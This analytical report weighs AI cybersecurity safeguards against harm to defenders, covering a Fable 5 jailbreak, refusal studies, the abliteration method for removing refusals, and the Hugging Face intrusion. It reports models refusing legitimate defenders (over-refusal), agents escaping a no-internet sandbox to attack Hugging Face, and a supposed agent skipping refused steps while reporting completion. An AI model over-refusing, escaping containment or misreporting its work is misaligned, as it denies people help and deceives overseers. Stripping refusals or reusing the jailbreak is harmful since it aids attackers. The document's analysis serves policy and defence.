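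As an invented example, suppose the classifier receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them from attackers. With a high cut-off, it blocks 80 of the attackers' requests and 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. When the developer lowers the cut-off, it blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 990 legitimate ones. The change stops 19 more harmful requests and causes 891 more false refusals, or about 47 for each harmful request stopped. By the break-even rule, the change is worthwhile only if helping one attacker adds more than about 47 times the loss that helping one defender prevents.

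Anthropic creates a safety margin by setting a low cut-off for blocking requests, so a request to fix a known flaw can be blocked even if its rules class the request as benign. This does not establish how often defenders are blocked in this way.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. If a jailbreak gets slightly past the cut-off, the user may only get help with requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor in this sense. It worries more about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

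A developer can train a better classifier to block fewer defenders and let fewer attackers through, but this doesn't help when a defender and an attacker send identical requests. A block can also be a sign that the code has a flaw. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents this as a clue for defenders, though an attacker could presumably use it too.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

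Before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower gap. When they gave Fable 5 code with security flaws, the model declined to review the code but agreed to repair it. Their report described several vulnerabilities that the model had identified and, for one of them, code showing how to exploit it.

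Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon worried mainly about the proofs of concept, according to people familiar with the company's concerns. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration, which was already uneasy about Chinese access to Mythos. Officials reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get around the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

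The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The ban on foreign nationals covered the company's own employees, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process. It also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

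Two days later, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and other security leaders published an open letter to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access* gives the letter's title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The letter had about 100 signatures by Monday and nearly 150 soon afterwards. In a passage that Stan quotes, the signers argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Many of the signers ran or worked for security companies, so they had both a commercial interest in strong models and direct experience of using them.

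Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

### Measuring the gain against tools that already exist

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried eight models on the single exploit demonstration, and all of them reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the open letter also listed GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models that could do what Amazon's report described.

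An attacker would therefore have gained almost nothing by choosing Fable 5 to exploit the flaws in the report, so s, the extra chance of a successful attack in the break-even rule, would be close to zero.

The government still had a reason to worry, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 and only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. That fairly describes the results, but it is weaker evidence about what the technique might have done on other code. The Amazon researchers had used code with known flaws and flaws that they had planted themselves, and success on those doesn't show whether the model, when asked to repair harder code, would also have found flaws that no other model could.

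Anthropic then proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, regardless of the other factors.

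Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same answer would add nothing. A developer using this scale therefore has to keep checking what other tools can do, and should drop restrictions as those tools improve.

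The proposal gives most weight to jailbreaks that help experts. That makes sense if experts carry out the worst attacks, but it may undercount a jailbreak that lets many beginners do what previously took an expert. Xiao and colleagues concluded that one person with a few thousand dollars and no special expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. This would save an expert time, but it would give a beginner a new ability.

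### Whether Anthropic could block the behaviour without harming defence

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, to read the Amazon report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. Defenders need a model that can repair the flaws in a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm it. The model must be able to find flaws to do any of that, so a developer can't remove that ability without also losing the repairs.

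Moussouris had also seen export rules go wrong. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered ordinary work such as reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She spent years on the US expert group that eventually won exemptions for defenders.

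The new classifier partly contradicts her claim about Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and called both extraordinarily strong. So Anthropic could stop the specific behaviour that had alarmed the government, and doing so took about two weeks.

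But Anthropic only put a better filter around the model, which can still find flaws. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and someone may find another way of asking.

Moussouris was right about the harm to defenders. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is the work she wanted to protect. The company has not said how much more often, so the harm could be anything from a minor nuisance to a serious loss.

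For simple flaws, the new classifier may change very little for defenders or attackers, which complicates both sides' arguments. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find every flaw in the Amazon report, according to Anthropic's own test. Unless Opus's safeguards also intervene, a defender with a simple flaw still gets a repair, and an attacker still learns where the flaw is.

Blocking the request matters more for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. It keeps an attacker from learning about such a flaw, but it also leaves a defender without the repair, and the defender may never find out the flaw exists. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 within months. If she was right, attackers would soon be able to find those flaws without Fable 5, while defenders who relied on it would still lack the repairs.

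## How often defenders are refused, and what they do next

Tighter safeguards harm defence only if they block people who would otherwise have fixed something and who can't get the same help elsewhere. In the break-even rule, both conditions affect f, the extra chance of a timely fix that a defender gets from the model. A model does defenders little harm if it refuses one in a hundred of them, or if it refuses half but they can all get the same help from another model within minutes.

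### Questions from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional hackers who have permission to attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the competition and counted how often AI models refused them. Since every student was a defender, the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

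The three models, all from 2024, refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%. A refusal could be a flat no, a suggestion to consult a professional, or generic advice with nothing the student could act on.

Refusal rates varied even more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities and 18.9% of requests for help with an incident. They refused no requests to analyse logs.

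The researchers also searched the prompts for 11 words that are common in attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. Some students said in their prompts that they had permission or were on the "blue team", the security term for defenders. The models refused these prompts more often (21.8%) than prompts without such a claim (11.6%).

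Campbell and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive. The model may also have learned to distrust anyone who claims to be a security researcher, because attackers often do so to get around safeguards. That distrust would be reasonable, since anyone can claim to be a defender.

### Problems with the competition figures

Attack vocabulary accounts for only a small part of the refusals. If x is the share of prompts that contained it, then

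0.305x + 0.112(1 − x) = 0.122,

which makes x about 5%. That is roughly 120 prompts, with about 36 refusals. The other 255 or so refusals, about seven in every eight, fell on prompts with none of the 11 words. A student who avoided those words would still have met a refusal about once in every nine prompts.

The same problem weakens the paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, because only about ten prompts contained both.

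Campbell and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each program by how often it rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one, so guessing would score 50%. A program given only the attack words and the claims of permission scored 57%, while one given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 83%. The refusals apparently depended more on what a prompt was about than on particular words.

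The differences in refusal rates don't show what caused the refusals. The paper describes the prompts with and without attack vocabulary as equivalent in meaning, but the researchers sorted prompts students had already written. A student who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for something riskier. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. It was for a competition try-out, but would be just as useful to an intruder.

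The researchers ran one experiment, on claims of permission. When they had a language model rewrite prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from about 29 refusals to about 18. This suggests that the claims caused some refusals. But a model can answer a prompt that it refused a minute earlier, so a few of those students might have got an answer by resending the original prompt. The researchers don't report testing this.

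The refusal counts are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers identified refusals by searching the models' answers for set phrases such as "I can't help". One of these phrases, "could be used for", also appears in helpful answers. To check the method, three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the answers, so the search must have wrongly flagged about 35 of the 200 and missed about 5.

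Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but the overall rate may be closer to the true one than that suggests. The search flagged a much smaller share of answers in the full set than in the sample, which left many more unflagged answers that could be missed refusals. If the sample's error rates hold throughout, missed refusals and wrongly flagged answers roughly cancel out, and the true rate is still about 12%. But more than a third of the 291 answers counted as refusals would then be wrongly flagged, which makes the breakdowns by task and wording much less reliable than the total.

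Another weakness is that the paper doesn't give the number of prompts behind each task's refusal rate. The 43.8% for system hardening could be seven refusals in 16 prompts or 70 in 160.

The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have been the closest thing to a test of whether refusals made the defence worse. The paper reports no result from this comparison, so it provides no evidence that refusals lowered any team's score.

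Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out two years before Fable 5, and many of Fable 5's refusals come from separate classifiers that Anthropic adjusts from one release to the next. The students were also keeping systems running under attack rather than repairing code. The study is good evidence that models have refused real defenders fairly often, but weak evidence of how often a 2026 model refuses someone who wants a patch.

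### Models with their refusals removed

A model can fail a defender by refusing or by answering badly. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Beyond Refusal* by comparing two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with versions that other people had modified to remove the refusals.

The stripping technique is called abliteration. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, h. Someone averages these lists over many prompts that the model refuses, then over many that it answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction r that roughly represents refusal. The next step is to subtract the part of h that lies along r:

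h′ = h − α r (r · h)

Here α controls how much to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. Building the same subtraction into the model's weights makes the change permanent. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can do this, so its developer can't rely on refusals to stop attackers from using it.

Refusals hardly mattered for simple questions. When the researchers asked whether a piece of code contained a flaw, both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time, and the original was right slightly more often than the version with refusals removed (58.4% against 57.2%). The modified models were slightly better at locating the faulty line. The modified Gemma's first guess was right 10.1% of the time, against 9.0% for the original. For Qwen, the rates were 7.0% and 4.1%.

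The gap was much wider when the researchers asked Gemma to repair code. They requested a patch for each of 59 real flaws in Java programs, using three wordings, which made 177 requests for each version of the model. One wording was an ordinary code review, another added that the user had permission to inspect the code, and the third used security language, such as asking whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

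| Stage the patch reached | Original Gemma | Gemma without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contained a usable patch | 53 | 120 |
| The patch could be applied to the program | 44 | 115 |
| The patched program compiled | 16 | 58 |
| The proof of concept no longer worked | 3 | 12 |
| The program also passed its other tests | 2 | 6 |

The wording of the request caused most of the original model's problems. It produced 32 usable patches out of 59 when the user asked for an ordinary code review, 13 when the user mentioned permission, and 8 when the user wrote in security terms. Both of its complete repairs came from the ordinary wording. Five of the stripped model's six complete repairs came from the other two wordings.

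With ordinary wording, the original model did at least as well as the stripped model, completing two Java repairs while the stripped model completed one. Li and colleagues then tried the same wording on flaws in other languages. The original repaired 6 of 71 flaws in Python, and the stripped model repaired 5. In C and C++, the original repaired 7 of 65, and the stripped model repaired 4. Including Java, the original made 15 repairs and the stripped model made 10.

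These counts are too small to prove that either version is better. They suggest that refusals did not hurt defenders who asked in ordinary programming terms, but that those who wrote like security professionals got almost no working patches. Some of the unusable answers may have been badly formatted rather than refused, and abliteration may change more than a model's willingness to answer.

For the two wordings that led to refusals, removing the refusals raised the number of complete repairs from none to five in 118 requests, or about four percentage points. That is a rough estimate of how much refusals lowered f for Gemma. Gemma seldom produced a working repair even without refusals, so refusals prevented few repairs. The effect could be much larger for a stronger model.

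### Refusal figures for current models

The published figures for Fable 5 range from under 5% to nearly 100%, because they count different things.

When the model came out in June, Anthropic said that under 5% of all sessions fell back to a weaker model, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Those fallbacks include correct blocks, and the total includes sessions about things like recipes or tax returns, which a security classifier has little reason to interrupt. If 2% of sessions were about security and the classifiers blocked something in every one, the overall figure could still be under 5%.

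*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 on its general index, the weaker model took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Test questions may be closer to attack work than most of what defenders ask, so Fable 5 did not necessarily refuse nearly every defender, but a security worker's chance of being blocked was probably well above 5%.

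Anthropic has since made its classifiers more precise. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic also began letting all users search source code for flaws. It kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at security work, and the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

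Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Anthropic's chat site and two of its other products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false refusals.

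The 55% is a share of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked, not of all the requests that users sent. If Fable 5.1 blocked 10 in every 100 security requests, a 60% cut would leave 4 blocked. If it blocked 1 in 100, the same cut would leave 1 in 250 blocked. Nobody can tell which example is closer to the truth without knowing what share of security requests Fable 5.1 blocked.

The two 60% cuts also can't be combined into an 84% fall in false refusals since June, because the September figure covers blocks that Anthropic considers mistaken and the November figure covers all blocks. Even so, a complaint about Fable 5 from June describes a noticeably stricter product than the one on sale in December.

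### Rewording, manual work and weaker models

The easiest response to a refusal is to reword the request, and this often works. Campbell and colleagues cut refusals by more than a third by removing claims of permission from requests, and Gemma produced four times as many usable patches when asked for an ordinary code review as when the request was phrased in security terms.

Rewording a request works for attackers too. Llama 3.3 refused to write the student's password-guessing program until the researchers changed a few words, such as "competition try-out" to "challenge", and then it gave a full outline. The program would have been just as useful to an intruder under either description. A safeguard this easy to bypass may delay an attacker no more than the minute it takes an honest user to reword the request.

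A person has to notice a refusal before they can reword the request. Campbell and colleagues worry about automated agents that handle an incident from start to finish. If a model refuses one step, such an agent might skip it and report the job as complete. The researchers didn't test this, but it would be worse than an ordinary refusal because the owner would believe the system was safe.

Someone who can't get an answer from any model may do the work by hand, as techtipsy could with the one-line fix. The size of the setback then depends more on how much of the job the model would have done than on how annoying the refusal is.

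Defenders often don't have to look for a substitute, because the developer supplies a weaker model. Anthropic still uses Opus 4.8, which is several releases old, to handle cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks.

Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and chip performance. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, according to paddo. None of the tasks was about cybersecurity, but Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier version of its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The gap is about three tasks, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

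In the other comparison, Anthropic tested how well its models find flaws, using 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, according to Pogorelec. A defender who had to use Opus 5.5 instead would miss about 150 more flaws, or one in twelve of the total. Opus 4.8, which is older, would probably miss more. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

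So a weaker model can do most of the work, but it can't replace the stronger one for some flaws. Defenders probably lose less by using a weaker model when they already know where the flaw is, because they don't need the model to find it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known case of a model refusing a defender followed a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share open-weight models and datasets. The company's security team found that leading commercial models would not help analyse the attack.

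The attack came from OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) later explained that, to measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their refusals and turned off the classifiers that guard its public products. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software packages for them.

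OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, reproduced one of the exploits. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks searched online for solutions and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

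On 11 July the agents copied passwords and other secrets from Hugging Face's servers by using a flaw in the way the company read one type of data file. They then used a second flaw to run their own commands. By the next day they had administrator-level control of several groups of servers. The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the benchmark.

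Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to work out what the intruder had touched, which credentials it had stolen and which of its actions were decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models. The requests included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them.

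The disclosure didn't name the models, but a later report from the company identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Under rules Anthropic published the same month, Fable 5's classifiers were not meant to block incident response or malware analysis, so Fable's refusals were probably mistakes by Anthropic's standard.

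The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help, they reconstructed the attack and decoded most of the intruder's disguised commands. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

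Hugging Face fixed the flaws the intruder had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to help revoke some credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI then added the company to its verified access programme.

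Critics of refusals cited the case before anyone outside OpenAI knew where the attack had come from. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who wrote that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that a company can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the company was more restrained in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

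Sacks was right that the safeguards got in the way, but it is harder to establish by how much. The team lost time on blocked requests and on getting GLM-5.2 to work, and the disclosure gives no figure for either. The saving of days compares AI with manual work, so it indicates how much time the team would have lost if no model had been available, not how much it lost to refusals.

The refusals hindered the investigation of the intrusion, but Hugging Face repaired the flaws anyway. A slower investigation could still have increased the company's exposure, because a stolen password remains useful until someone discovers the theft. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the intruder gained anything from the delay.

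The case also doesn't show that attackers get around refusals. The developer itself had turned down the models' safeguards, although Hugging Face had assumed that the intruder was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. A supporter of refusals could fairly point out that the attack came from models running without the protections that the public versions have.

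Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared to switch. Its business is hosting open-weight models, and it had the hardware to run a large one and staff who knew how to use it. The timing was also lucky. Forlini reports that GLM-5.2 was considered roughly equal to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it had been out for only about a month. If the attack had happened in May, the team would have had to use an older model.

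In a letter in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the newsletter's writer says their team recently had its "own version" of the experience. Hugging Face advises companies to choose an open-weight model and have it ready before an incident. That's sensible for a company with a security team, but the owner of a hijacked Ghost site is unlikely to have a suitable server or know how to set one up.

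### Delay and giving up

A refusal that only delays a defender does far less harm than one that makes them give up. Suppose an unpatched system has a 1% chance of being attacked on any given day. If a refusal delays the patch by three hours while the defender finds another model, it adds about an eighth of a percentage point to the chance of an attack. A three-day delay for manual work would add about three points. If the defender gives up and never installs a patch, the chance of an attack within a year is 97%.

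The real daily risk varies a lot. For an obscure flaw it may be close to zero, so that even a month's delay is harmless. It is much higher in the first days after a flaw like the ones in PaperCut becomes public. During an intrusion, an attacker may be doing more damage every minute, so a three-hour delay would matter far more than in the example. This makes refusing to help with incident response particularly harmful.

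People with a deadline, a budget and some expertise probably don't often give up when a model refuses. Hugging Face's team and techtipsy both kept going. The people most likely to give up are those who had no expert to ask except the chatbot. They are also the least likely to write a blog post about it, so published complaints come mainly from defenders who found another way.

None of the evidence above includes a confirmed case of a flaw that stayed open because a model refused to help. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals but didn't follow the students afterwards. Li and colleagues counted failed patches but didn't let anyone try another tool. Anthropic's figures show the number of blocks, but not whether blocked users later fixed the flaw or abandoned it.

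An experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could randomly assign developers to two groups and give both the same flawed programs to fix. One group would use a model with its usual safeguards, and the other would use the same model without them. Both groups would be free to reword their requests, use other models or ask a colleague. The difference in the number of flaws still open after a week would directly measure the effect of refusals. Including people who maintain small websites alongside professional programmers would be useful, because refusals could affect the website maintainers several times as much.

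## How far AI help reduces the number of unpatched flaws

When a model refuses to help a defender, systems lose only the repairs that the model would have helped to complete. A repair protects a system only after someone has written a patch, the patch has proved correct, the program's maintainers have released it, and the system's owner has installed it. If any of these steps fails, the flaw stays open, so a model that writes patches in minutes may still close few flaws.

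Not every defender goes through all four steps. Ghost's developers wrote and released a patch, but the people running Ghost sites only had to install it. An engineer repairing a company's private product has no outside maintainer to persuade. Most of the published evidence is about writing a patch and getting it right.

### 1Password's test on six hard flaws

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026), a study by the password manager company 1Password, tested whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six serious flaws in programs that included Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes required changes in several places and were probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Both models ran with the looser safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic give to vetted security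 workers, so most failures were probably due to a lack of skill rather than refusals.

Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three working arrangements. The model wrote a single patch in one arrangement, could revise its work after a test in another, and could explore the code freely in the third. Some prompts described the flaw correctly, while others contained mistakes like those a hurried developer might make. The researchers threw out 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The two models then graded the patches, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed.

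Only 26.0% of the patches removed the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but changed something unrelated, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The share that removed the flaw without side effects was 31% when the prompt contained only correct information and 15% when it contained wrong information about the cause or the fix.

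More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to business software, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The models often blocked certain characters in the text when they should have replaced the component with a restricted one. An attacker who could write the same command without those characters might still get through. Keith Hoodlet, who headed the research unit, put the rate of sound repairs at about 17% after the team excluded the fragile ones, according to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*.

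Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, and about one patch in four was clean, so a clean patch cost around $10. That is cheap, but somebody still has to work out which patches are clean.

Trail of Bits, a security company, called the test misleading. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the company objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the researchers used only the default reasoning settings. By the company's count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, though it accepted that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. Trail of Bits was not neutral, because it repairs open-source software with OpenAI's models in a programme called Patch the Planet, and Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* had used two of that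 programme's patches to illustrate the limits of AI repair.

Other critics attacked the quality of the research. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, found arithmetic errors in the paper and complained that it ignored earlier work. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the paper reports that its grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If that is right, some patches graded as clean were not, and the true share of clean repairs is below 26%.

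The 26% average depends on how many misleading prompts 1Password included, so it doesn't describe any particular developer. The 31% figure better fits developers like Ghost's, who had an accurate report. But it comes from only six flaws, all chosen for their difficulty, and success varied a lot between them.

### Why other tests give better results

Two academic tests from autumn 2026 used many more flaws.

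| Test | Model | Stopped the supplied exploit | Passed the strictest checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six complex flaws (1Password) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 86%, by Trail of Bits' count | 26% |
| 112 flaws in C, C++, Go and Rust (Le and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% |
| 213 flaws in C and C++ (Shen and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59% |

The rate at which models can stop a known exploit is nearly the same in all three tests. The rate of correct repairs varies much more, partly because each test has a different definition of a correct repair.

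Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, added the tests that a program's own developers had written alongside the official fix. Those tests can catch a patch that stops the crash in the wrong way. For example, a function in the programming language PHP crashed when asked for a range from 9.9 to an empty list. A patch could stop the crash by raising an error whenever either end of the range is not text, but it would then reject a range from the number 9.9 to the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. PHP's existing tests didn't cover this case, so both the wrong patch and the right one passed them. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, observes that a leaderboard that checks only for the crash would count every patch like this as a success.

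A patch that fails the developers' tests may still keep attackers out, so the 61% probably understates how often Opus 4.7 closed the hole.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a deliberately hard test of how well AI agents patch security flaws. Agents tend to patch the functions listed in a crash report, which are those that were running when the program failed, so the researchers picked flaws whose cause lay elsewhere. They had also found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark closely resembled the historical fixes, which the models may have memorised. They therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of each program and rewrote the surrounding code. To check each patch, they ran many variations of the original exploit against it and compared the program's output on ordinary inputs with that of a correctly repaired version.

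The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, repaired 59.2% of the 213 flaws, and 67 were not repaired by any of the 11 agents. Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the supplied exploit but failed a later check. In 41 of them, it had added a narrow safeguard near the crash that other inputs could bypass. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the success rate only to 61.5%.

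Shen and colleagues also tested the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automatic bug-finding and repair that used 63 planted flaws and was concluded in 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. On the new test, even with 2026 models, the three systems repaired 48.4%, 42.7% and 29.6% of the flaws, and all did worse than Codex. One of them tried to fix a flaw in a network analysis library by deleting the feature that contained it. The designers had built their systems around weaker models, with rigid procedures that now restrict stronger ones. For instance, one component of the leading system can change only a single function at a time.

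The information a model receives also affects how well it repairs flaws. When Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 a readable proof of concept for each of 62 flaws in Go programs, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share that passed the developers' tests rose much less, from 41.9% to 48.4%, a difference of four flaws. For 25 flaws in C and C++, where the proof of concept was usually an unreadable block of data, providing it changed neither figure. A developer that stops its model from handling proofs of concept therefore makes some repairs worse, but probably not many.

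Models are getting better at patching flaws. Meta (2025) recounts that an early Google system fixed 15% of the crashes in Google's own collection. In the test by Le and colleagues, the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 43.8% with Sonnet 4.0 to 60.7% with Opus 4.7. None of the three tests in the table included Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which may do better.

Opus 4.8 answers the security requests that Fable blocks. Running inside Claude Code, it repaired 56.8% of the flaws in PatchBench, slightly fewer than Codex.

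### When a wrong patch does more harm than a refusal

Le and colleagues go a little too far when they call a patch that blocks the proof of concept but breaks part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all". If attackers are all copying one published exploit, a patch that blocks only that exploit will stop most of them for a while. The patch does harm, as the paper says, by giving false assurance. Its owner may assume the flaw is fixed and do nothing more, whereas someone who gets a refusal knows that the flaw is still open and may switch the feature off, ask a colleague or wait for an official fix.

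This affects f, the extra chance of a timely fix in the break-even rule. Let p be the share of the model's patches that are correct, c the share of wrong patches that the defender catches, and b the chance that the defender would fix the flaw without the model. If catching a wrong patch puts the defender back where a refusal would have left them, then

f = p + (1 − p) × c × b − b.

Suppose that a refused defender has a 60% chance of fixing the flaw some other way (b = 0.6). The model's help then changes the chance of a fix by these amounts:

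| Share of patches that are correct | Defender catches no wrong patches | Catches half | Catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | −34 points | −12 points | +6 points |
| 59% | −1 point | +11 points | +21 points |

Even with the better patches, a defender who doesn't check them gains nothing from the model. The results would be much better for a simple flaw like Ghost's, where most of the model's patches would probably be right. They are also better for people with no other source of help, because when b is zero, f equals p and any correct patch is a gain. The formula leaves out patches that add a new flaw, which were 4.5% of those in 1Password's original paper, according to flyingpenguin.

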